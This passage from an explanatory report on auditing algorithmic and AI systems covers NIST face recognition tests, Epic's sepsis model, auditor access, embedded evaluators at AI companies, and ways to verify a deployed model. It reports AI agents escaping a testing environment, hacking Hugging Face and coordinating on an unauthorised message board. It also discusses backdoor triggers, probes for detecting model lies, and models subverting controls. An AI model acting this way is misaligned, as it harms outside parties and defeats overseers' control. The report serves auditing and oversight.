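NIST's face recognition tests follow most of these steps. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers don't hold. Grother describes the tests as free, black-box and public. According to NIST, a developer may submit to the main tests once every four months, which limits how much it can learn by trial and error. NIST also tests iris recognition on data withheld from developers.

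In the one-to-one test, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person. The *false match rate* is the share of pairs of different people that the software wrongly accepts, and the *false non-match rate* is the share of pairs of the same person that it wrongly rejects. A developer can make either rate look good by moving the threshold for a match, so NIST reports one rate with the other held at a fixed level.

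Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* counts more than 350 algorithms in the March 2026 results. Iris ID's algorithm ranked 112th in a category that uses border-crossing photographs. It failed to match 1.08% of pairs showing the same person, at a threshold that wrongly matched one in a million pairs showing different people.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives false match rates by sex, five age groups and five regions of birth. These rates can differ greatly. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide updated in December 2025, shows results for an algorithm from Innovatrics, which Biometric Update lists among the most accurate developers. At a single threshold, the algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

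Even tiny error rates matter when software compares one face with a whole database. In an example from NIST, the software wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of women. If it searches a database of 20,000 women for someone who isn't there, it has about an 18% chance of producing a false match.

NIST compares how such searches perform across groups using a database of 727,975 photographs of about 350,000 people. With one algorithm, false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for East European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women.

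The makeup of the database also affects these figures. It holds 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more chances to match the wrong person. NIST suggests dividing each figure by the size of the group as a rough correction, which reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold. A shop with a different database would get different figures.

NIST has published results by demographic group since 2019, when it reported on nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million images. Some developers have since reduced the gaps between groups. But NIST lacks detailed data on ethnicity, so it uses country of birth instead. Critics say its photographs are better than those taken by cameras in everyday use. NIST replies that rates of false matches differ between groups even with good photographs, but it concedes that it has not fully worked out how poor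 photographs affect those differences.

Grother notes that a result from a NIST face recognition test isn't a certification. Police often set no similarity threshold, so the software lists the most similar faces even when the right person isn't in the database. Whether the police then arrest the wrong person depends on the officer who checks the list, and NIST tests only the algorithm. NIST's results can still be useful evidence about a developer's claims, and the FTC cited them in its case against IntelliVision, a face recognition company.

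### The Epic sepsis model

Labels and case mix have mattered a great deal in hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the test found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. When it raised an alert, the patient had sepsis only 12% of the time. It flagged only 183 sepsis patients whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics, the group for whom an alert is most useful. They made up 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

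University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the discrepancy to how Epic developed the model. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and discarded scores recorded after a clinician stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

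The first version also used antibiotics as an input. This resembles leakage, since a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in other outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

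Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set each health system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
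| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Epic told the researchers in an online meeting that its own figure was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results broadly supported the developer. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. But staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours, and a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

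The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if a blood count isn't available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they counted as missed, the model would have caught only about 42% of cases there.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much the choice of label matters. They ran the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals and scored the same predictions against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

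The AUROC also depended on which patients were included. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, it was 0.92 for emergency patients who went home and 0.75 for those the hospital admitted. The patients who went home made up 68% of all visits and very few had sepsis, so they probably helped raise the overall figure. The 0.75 is more relevant to a hospital that wants to monitor its admitted patients.

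### When a result expires

An accuracy result applies to one version of a system. The threshold that gave a certain error rate in one version may give a different rate in the next, even if the product's name stays the same. NIST's *FRIFTE E1N Report Card nec+0003* (2026), on a fingerprint system, lists a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) for the software library that NIST tested. The checksum identifies the software that the result covers, but does not by itself prove that a customer runs the same files.

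Training a model locally makes its results even less likely to hold at other sites. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had adjusted the second version of Epic's model using data from their own past patients, so each ran a somewhat different model. The study could not show how well the model works without that adjustment.

A result can also go out of date even when the software stays the same. If the text detector's developer starts selling to marketing agencies as well as universities, its old accuracy figure won't cover the agencies' text. The system may also change how people behave. In the sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which could make the alert look correct when it wasn't. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found sepsis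 rates stayed in line with earlier years. Dutta and colleagues avoided it by hiding the scores from clinicians during their test. They found no decline in performance, but their data covered less than six months.

An audit report should therefore list the changes that would require a new test. Customers also have to act on new results. In August 2025, three years after Epic released the better version of its sepsis model, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first.

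## How much access does an auditor need, and how much do companies grant?

NIST's testers measure how often face recognition software makes a wrong match, which they can count from its outputs without looking inside the software. An auditor of the hiring tool may have harder questions that outputs alone may not answer, such as why women score lower or whether some odd phrase in an application would produce an absurd score.

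### What more access adds

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. When they wrote in 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading developers' models could do little more than query the models and read a few documents, such as model cards (short descriptions of a model). They compare this to judging software without reading or changing its source code.

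The biggest difficulty is the number of possible inputs. Replacing one word of a 500-word CV with a word from a 50,000-word vocabulary gives about 25 million versions. An auditor can't try them all, so the results depend on which ones seem relevant enough to test. Casper and colleagues warn that black-box tests are unreliable at finding failures outside the usual test sets. One such failure is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has trained into a model. If the word "heliotrope" added 30 points to any CV, an auditor who submitted only ordinary applications would almost certainly miss it.

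With white-box access, the auditor can search more cleverly by using the model's *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how much the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Suppose the hiring tool takes 100 numerical inputs. Without seeing inside, the auditor can estimate the gradient by submitting one application and then 100 variants, each with one input nudged:

effect of an input ≈ (score after the nudge − original score) ÷ size of the nudge

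That takes 101 queries, while an auditor with the weights gets all 100 numbers from one calculation. The saving hardly matters for a tool this small, but it is important for a language model that reads whole CVs, because the auditor can use the gradient to roughly rank all 25 million word swaps and then test the most promising ones.

White-box access also lets an auditor study the model's activations, for example to see whether they contain information about an applicant's sex that the application never stated. The score might not depend on that information, so the auditor would still have to alter it and see whether the score changes. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more. Casper and colleagues recommend this for finding dormant abilities. If the developer had trained the tool to ignore signs of sex, an auditor could retrain it slightly, as a customer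 might when adapting it, and check whether the earlier bias came back.

Outside-the-box access helps with different problems. An auditor with the training data can see that the tool learned from ten years of decisions by recruiters who preferred men. The developer's internal test results can show which weaknesses the company already knows about, so the auditor can look for others. The code may show that a separate filter sits between the model and the customer. Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box auditor can't test such a filter separately from the model, so a good result might vanish if a customer switched the filter off.

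Applied to the hiring tool, the needs look roughly like this:

| Audit question | Most useful access |
|---|---|
| Do men and women reach the cut-off at similar rates? | The retail chain's records of applicants and scores |
| Does changing only the name change the score? | Black-box queries |
| Is there a rare input that produces an absurd score? | Weights and gradients |
| Does the model use a stand-in for sex that nobody has thought of? | Weights and activations, plus training data |
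| What did the developer measure "accurate" against? | Documents and staff |
| Did the test material leak into training? | Training data |

To answer most questions in an ordinary bias audit, an auditor needs records more than model weights. Casper and colleagues argue for access to both. They also ask auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret a clean result without knowing what the auditor was able to look for.

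### Why companies hold back

Companies usually worry most about their trade secrets. The hiring tool's weights are nearly the whole product, and anyone with a copy could run it without paying. Companies also worry about privacy, because the training data may include thousands of CVs from people who never agreed to let an auditor read them. With the most capable models, security is a concern too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

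Giving auditors access carries real risks, but withholding the weights doesn't remove them. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with only query access worked out characteristics of a model, extracted its training data, trained cheaper imitations of it or bypassed its safeguards. A company that sells access to its model already accepts some of this risk from every customer, so it is harder to justify refusing the same access to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

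Casper and colleagues propose safeguards for deeper access. A developer can let auditors run any analysis on its servers without letting them copy the weights, which the paper calls "de facto white-box" access. The auditor of the hiring tool would send in a calculation and get back gradients or activations. A company can also require auditors to work in a secure room on its premises and bind them by contract. These measures protect weights and personal data better than they protect ideas, because an auditor who has read how a company trains its models will remember the method. Deeper access also requires the auditor to trust that the company's servers are running the right model.

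Some companies have argued that auditors don't need access to a system's internal workings. Casper and colleagues report that in 2021, while lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. They call the claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for a narrow question, such as a system's error rate on known cases. Researchers can test whether it holds for other questions.

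### Measuring what access is worth

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors with different amounts of three resources. The first was access, which ranged from the model's answer alone, to the raw score behind the answer, to the model's hidden layers (the successive stages of calculation between input and output). The second was data, meaning the number of queries the auditor could make. The third was computing capacity, meaning the size of the program the auditor used to analyse the answers.

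That program, the *probe*, is itself a small neural network. The researchers trained it on cases where they knew the correct answer, then tested it on new ones. They ran every combination of resources 64 times and looked for combinations that performed equally well. If an auditor with many queries and little access does as well as one with few queries and deep access, the company and the auditor can negotiate which combination to use.

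**Fairness gaps.** For this task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. Each learned from 5,000 invented cases with five features, including group membership. The researchers rewarded or penalised unequal treatment by different amounts during training, which gave the classifiers a wide range of demographic parity gaps. The probe then had to estimate a classifier's gap using between 4 and 100 queries and their answers.

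More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 or more adjustable numbers. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The retail chain's gap between men and women was 0.10, so an error of 0.10, the most that extra queries removed, could hide that gap entirely or produce a false one.

The result makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. The auditor can already see outputs but, as with the impact ratio, does not have enough of them.

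**Falsified answers.** A developer who wants to look fair could respond to an auditor's query about one application with the model's answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues simulated this in tests on another 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they substituted the model's response to the most similar case on which it reached the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The probe had to distinguish honest responses from substituted ones.

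The probe's score is its AUROC, here the probability that it rates a false response as more suspicious than an honest one. When the auditor saw only the classifier's decisions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance. Neither more queries nor a larger probe raised the score, because a bare "yes" doesn't show which application produced it.

Seeing the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. Together these gains bring the average to about 0.69. That average includes auditors who made only one query to each model, and more queries helped, up to about 100. Even so, an AUROC of 0.69 is far from reliable detection. The cheating was also fairly simple, since the internals that the probe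 saw came from the substituted case too. A developer who invented plausible internals to match the auditor's query would be harder to catch. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking many layers would be difficult, but they didn't test this.

The last task concerned lies by language models. It used four existing models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The models had labelled statements as true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and mislabelled a statement that it otherwise labelled correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

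| AUROC for spotting lies | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Adding one hidden layer, the one closest to the output, to 100 transcripts helped the audit slightly more than adding 2,900 transcripts. That layer provided nearly all of the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A company could therefore give an auditor most of what this particular audit needs by sharing a small part of the model's internals.

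The averages don't show how much results varied between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model when it used only the text of the reply. Its results on Mistral's model also kept improving as it was given access to deeper layers. A rule that set the level of access based on Gemma would therefore give auditors too little access to Mistral's model.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones, so an auditor who published only the first figure would badly mislead readers. In one new setting, a model under pressure to avoid harm chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. The probes for Meta's and Mistral's models scored 0.49 and 0.47 there, about the same as guessing. When the probes had access to hidden layers, extra transcripts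 usually made them slightly worse at detecting new lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes were learning peculiarities of their training examples, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie.

Other research is mixed on how much access to a model's internals helps. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. They also cite Parrack and colleagues (2026), who found that deception probes with white-box access only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

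These numbers should not be copied directly into a contract. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and were trained on synthetic data, while a real hiring tool might read several pages of text. The researchers trained their fairness probe on more than a thousand models whose gaps they knew, and an auditor of one commercial product can't do that. Their charts comparing combinations of resources plot the best of the 64 runs on the test data, so they somewhat overstate what an auditor could achieve. However, a better method might get more out of the same resources.

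"Data" in the study also includes queries, which an auditor with black-box access can easily make. But the retail chain's auditor had too few real applicants of known sex and race, which queries can't supply. The study also didn't vary access to documents, training data or staff, so it has no bearing on half of what Casper and colleagues asked for. A developer could fairly cite it when refusing to hand over weights for an impact ratio calculation, but not when refusing to hand over records.

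### From finished models to embedded evaluators

The most public arguments about access concern the safety of the most capable models, and several AI companies and their evaluators have recently published at least part of the terms of access. Auditors of hiring tools negotiate access too, but their contracts are usually private.

According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers, including Apollo, often used to see only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and that these risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Another problem is that some models recognise when they are being tested.

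Access widened during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside AI companies. This access included the models' raw chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. By September the heads of several companies had promised to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with employee-like access inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that embedding can also be safer for the company, because evaluators get deeper access under stronger security controls.

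### The Hugging Face inquiry

An incident in July 2026 was a major reason for those promises. AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation. They report that it covered only seven questions agreed in advance and that the investigators could not query the main model involved. The investigators could study what the agents had written and done, but couldn't rerun the model under different conditions to see what would have stopped it.

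The inquiry also covered a limited period. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the web version of the joint report, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) reported a narrower window of 7 to 13 July. According to Fortune, OpenAI's own 37-page report covered events from before the attack to the days after it, so the public has mainly OpenAI's account of how the company responded. The outsiders' 91-page analysis concentrated on how the agents had worked together.

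An inquiry on these terms was still better than none, and OpenAI had little legal reason to allow one. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not trigger California's reporting requirement for developers of the most capable models, because the requirement covers only "critical safety incidents", which are defined narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

### METR inside Anthropic

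Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access, on terms quoted in a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

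On 5 November, METR published its first big assessment under high access, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's unpublished figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. From this evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI.

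Readers of an audit may not see most of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could "accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

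For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. METR had started work two months before that announcement, so the assessment may have run on older terms. The redactions matter more than they would in a simple audit because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read it. A second group of experts would be most useful for evidence like this, but the redactions prevent them from checking it.

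METR reached its own conclusions despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It reached that view by comparing the public report with a private version and a large amount of other internal data.

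### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Later that month, the company published principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

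Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities within that run (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

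Goodfire, which specialises in analysing the internals of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz's view that this looks like contract work seems fair.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the most complete terms of access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce expects six weeks of access from early December to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw chains of thought. Its staff will also see selected alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends), many transcripts from earlier runs, and safety documents. OpenAI had to approve each staff member. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

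NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that the programme's scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues for interviews because employees tell auditors what they are missing. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may deter the employees whose information would be most awkward for the company.

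OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. Anthropic had made the last point in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Mowshowitz concluded that people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but should also say clearly that it falls short of what Altman promised.

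### Scope, redaction and publication

The terms below come from Goyal and colleagues (for the Hugging Face inquiry), METR's November assessment, Apollo Research's statement as Mowshowitz quotes it, and Transluce's announcement.

| | Scope | What the company may redact | What the outsiders may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry | Seven questions agreed in advance | Any non-public information | Their report, with a note of important redactions |
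| METR at Anthropic (November assessment) | AI's effect on the pace of research | Any non-public information | Their report, including whether findings depended on redacted evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion, in two stages | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports. Anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
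| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests. OpenAI decides on requests for more | Intellectual property and other non-public information | A report on released models only |

In all of these arrangements, the outsiders write their own conclusions and the company can't simply rewrite them. But a company that can redact any non-public fact can leave a conclusion with very little evidence to support it. Apollo Research's terms help by ruling out redactions made just because a finding is unfavourable. If a fact is both confidential and embarrassing, though, someone has to decide which was the reason for removing it.

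Transluce has a partial remedy for disputes, which can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, so at least one body besides Transluce and OpenAI's management can check the public report against them. The committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance. The public will not learn from Transluce how the internal-only model performed, although Apollo Research thinks some of the most severe risks arise during internal use.

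Pilots of six weeks or four months may be long enough to check a set of tests, but not to learn whether a company keeps its promises when a release date is close. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. All of these outsiders see only what the company agrees to show them, whereas the FTC can compel evidence.

Auditors of ordinary products could easily adopt one of Transluce's terms, which lets it publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The developer of the hiring tool could agree to the same term without revealing any trade secrets, and the retail chain would then learn if the auditor had asked for the training data and been refused.

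## How can an auditor tell that the system tested is the one in use?

Suppose an auditor finishes auditing the hiring tool in March. The report covers version 4.2 of the model, a cut-off score of 70 and last year's applications. By June the developer has released version 4.3. The retail chain has lowered the cut-off to 60 in its busiest shops and added a filter that rejects anyone who can't work weekends. Its recruiters now open only the twenty highest-scoring applications for each job. The developer still advertises the audit, but nobody has audited the system now in use.

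The system in use can differ from the one tested without any intent to mislead. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes how a service's configuration can change under the same model name while the provider still regards it as the same model. A company can also give an auditor evidence that doesn't represent normal use. Since audit results expire when a system changes, an auditor needs ways to notice the change.

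### Comparing the audited and public versions

If the tool always gives the same application the same score, the auditor can keep 600 applications and their scores from the audit and resubmit the applications to the live tool. A single changed score proves that the live system differs from the one tested. If all 600 match, the 3/n bound for rare failures lets the auditor rule out changes that affect more than about 0.5% of similar applications.

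Language models often answer the same prompt differently each time, so one mismatch means little. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two distributions. The auditor collects answers to the same kinds of prompt from a trusted copy of the model and from the public service, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. One statistic for this is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

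MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses prompts such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100", which cost very little because the answer is one token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the audited model answers 42 on 60% of tries and 37 on 40%, while the public one answers 42 on 30% and 37 on 70%. If identical answers count as 1 and different answers as 0, the average similarity is 0.52 within the first set, 0.58 within the second and 0.46 between them. MMD² is then 0.52 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. It would be close to zero for two identical models. To see how large MMD² could get by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate it each time.

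*One Token Is Enough* reports that one such test, Model Equality Testing, found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights.

A mismatch can occur even when the provider hasn't swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also change the outputs through default instructions and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. These mismatches are false alarms for a customer who only wants to know whether the right model is answering. The auditor of the hiring tool should still investigate them, because a new instruction can change who gets an interview.

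A match is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a match doesn't guarantee that a reseller is providing the model it advertises, because the test covers only the samples tried. The test needs a trusted copy of the audited version, or at least saved outputs from it. It can't detect changes the retail chain makes after it receives the score, such as applying a new cut-off.

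### Sampling live decisions

To cover the cut-off and the recruiters, the auditor needs records of actual decisions. A sound procedure has four steps:

1. The chain fixes its complete log of decisions for the period, so that it can't alter the log later without the auditor noticing.
2. The auditor picks entries at random.
3. The chain hands over the full record for each one, including the application, score, software version, cut-off and final decision.
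4. The auditor runs each application through the audited version and compares the results.

If a different version produced 2% of the decisions, a random sample of 150 decisions has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The same sample would show whether the chain used a cut-off of 70 and how often recruiters overruled the score.

The order of the first two steps matters because random selection offers little protection unless the pool of records is already fixed. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in proposing a similar procedure for checking banks' lending models, and suggests tying the pool to filings that banks must make anyway. The random numbers would come from a public source on a schedule published in advance, so that the supervisor couldn't influence the sample either. These parts are still a design, since the paper's experiment used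 a fixed, published string to select the records.

An auditor who samples the log is assuming that it is complete. If the weekend filter rejects applicants before the tool scores them, and logging begins only at scoring, the log will omit those applicants. The auditor can check for such gaps by comparing the number of log entries with another count, such as the number of confirmation emails the chain sent to applicants.

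### Collecting decisions from applicants

Applicants have their own evidence of what they submitted, when, and what reply they got, and neither company controls it. An auditor could ask for copies through a trade union or a job-seekers' charity. In the EU, applicants can also use data protection law to request the personal data a company holds about them, which may include their score.

Donated records are poor evidence of selection rates, because the people who donate aren't a random sample. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the chain interviews 300 of the women and 400 of the men, so the impact ratio is 0.75. If 5% of the interviewed applicants of each sex donate their records, along with 20% of the rejected women and 10% of the rejected men, the auditor receives records from 155 women, 15 of whom were interviewed, and 80 men, 20 of whom were interviewed. The impact ratio in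 the donated records is 0.39, which makes the disparity look far worse than it is.

Donated records are better evidence about the log. Each donor's application should appear there with the same date and outcome. If all of 60 donors appear, the 3/n bound suggests that the log omits at most about 5% of people like them. If even a few genuine applicants are missing, the chain needs to explain why. The auditor has to check that the donated records are authentic, and most applicants never see their score, so this check works best alongside log sampling.

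### Fixing a model's identity with a hash

A *cryptographic hash* is a checksum that is very hard to forge. Changing a single bit of a file almost certainly changes its hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. If the auditor publishes the hash of the model file from the March audit, anyone who later gets the live file can check whether the two files are identical.

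The developer can publish a hash of the weights without revealing the weights. But someone the auditor trusts has to calculate the hash on the live machine, or the auditor needs one of the stronger methods below.

A matching hash shows only that the hashed files are the same. If the auditor hashed the weights alone, the developer could rewrite the tool's instructions without changing the hash. The auditor should therefore also hash the instructions, filters and settings, and record the chain's cut-off. Harmless changes, such as saving the same weights in another format, also change the hash, so an auditor who finds a mismatch should ask what changed before concluding that the model is worse.

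### Proving a result without revealing the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company keep data secret while convincing an auditor that a calculation on the data gave a stated result. For the hiring tool, the company might prove that "the model with this published commitment gives an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on this fixed set of applications". A *commitment* works like a hash that also hides its contents, and it binds the developer to one set of weights.

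The developer first translates the calculation into a huge number of equations that all hold only if every step is right. It then encodes its working as polynomials and commits to them before learning which random points the auditor's software will check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the software picks a point at random from M possibilities,

chance that a false equation passes ≤ d/M

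If d is a million and M is about 2¹²⁴, the chance is less than 1 in 10³¹. The auditor can therefore check a few values instead of repeating the whole calculation. Extra random masking keeps those values from revealing anything about the weights.

Uddin and colleagues used such proofs to measure a demographic parity gap on 32,768 real US mortgage records. The result was within 0.0029 of the gap in the full held-out data, a difference consistent with sampling error. But the model was tiny, with four inputs such as income and loan amount. The prototype also lacked a separate commitment to the weights, so an examiner couldn't check that the proof used the same weights the bank had disclosed elsewhere.

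Other systems prove that a particular language model produced a particular answer. In 2024, the best of these needed up to 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive". In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion parameters and hides its weights. By default it proves only one token of the answer, which isn't much for a chatbot but could be enough for a hiring tool that answers "yes" or "no".

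*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of a reply, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so *Sable* suits models whose weights are already public.

Both systems prove the behaviour of an integer version of the model, which replaces the usual floating-point arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic. Solberg found that the integer version of one model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If the developer proves the integer version's behaviour but sells the original, the auditor must again compare two different systems.

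*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving random samples of the live service's calculations, with an allowance for rounding. The commitment covers hidden instructions as well as weights. At the default setting, however, a response can pass even if nearly half of the computation is outside the permitted tolerance. Reducing that share to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315. The prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a much smaller scale than the other two.

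### Hardware that attests which program ran

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a *trusted execution environment*, which the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip uses a key that nobody can extract to sign a statement, or attestation, containing a hash of the program.

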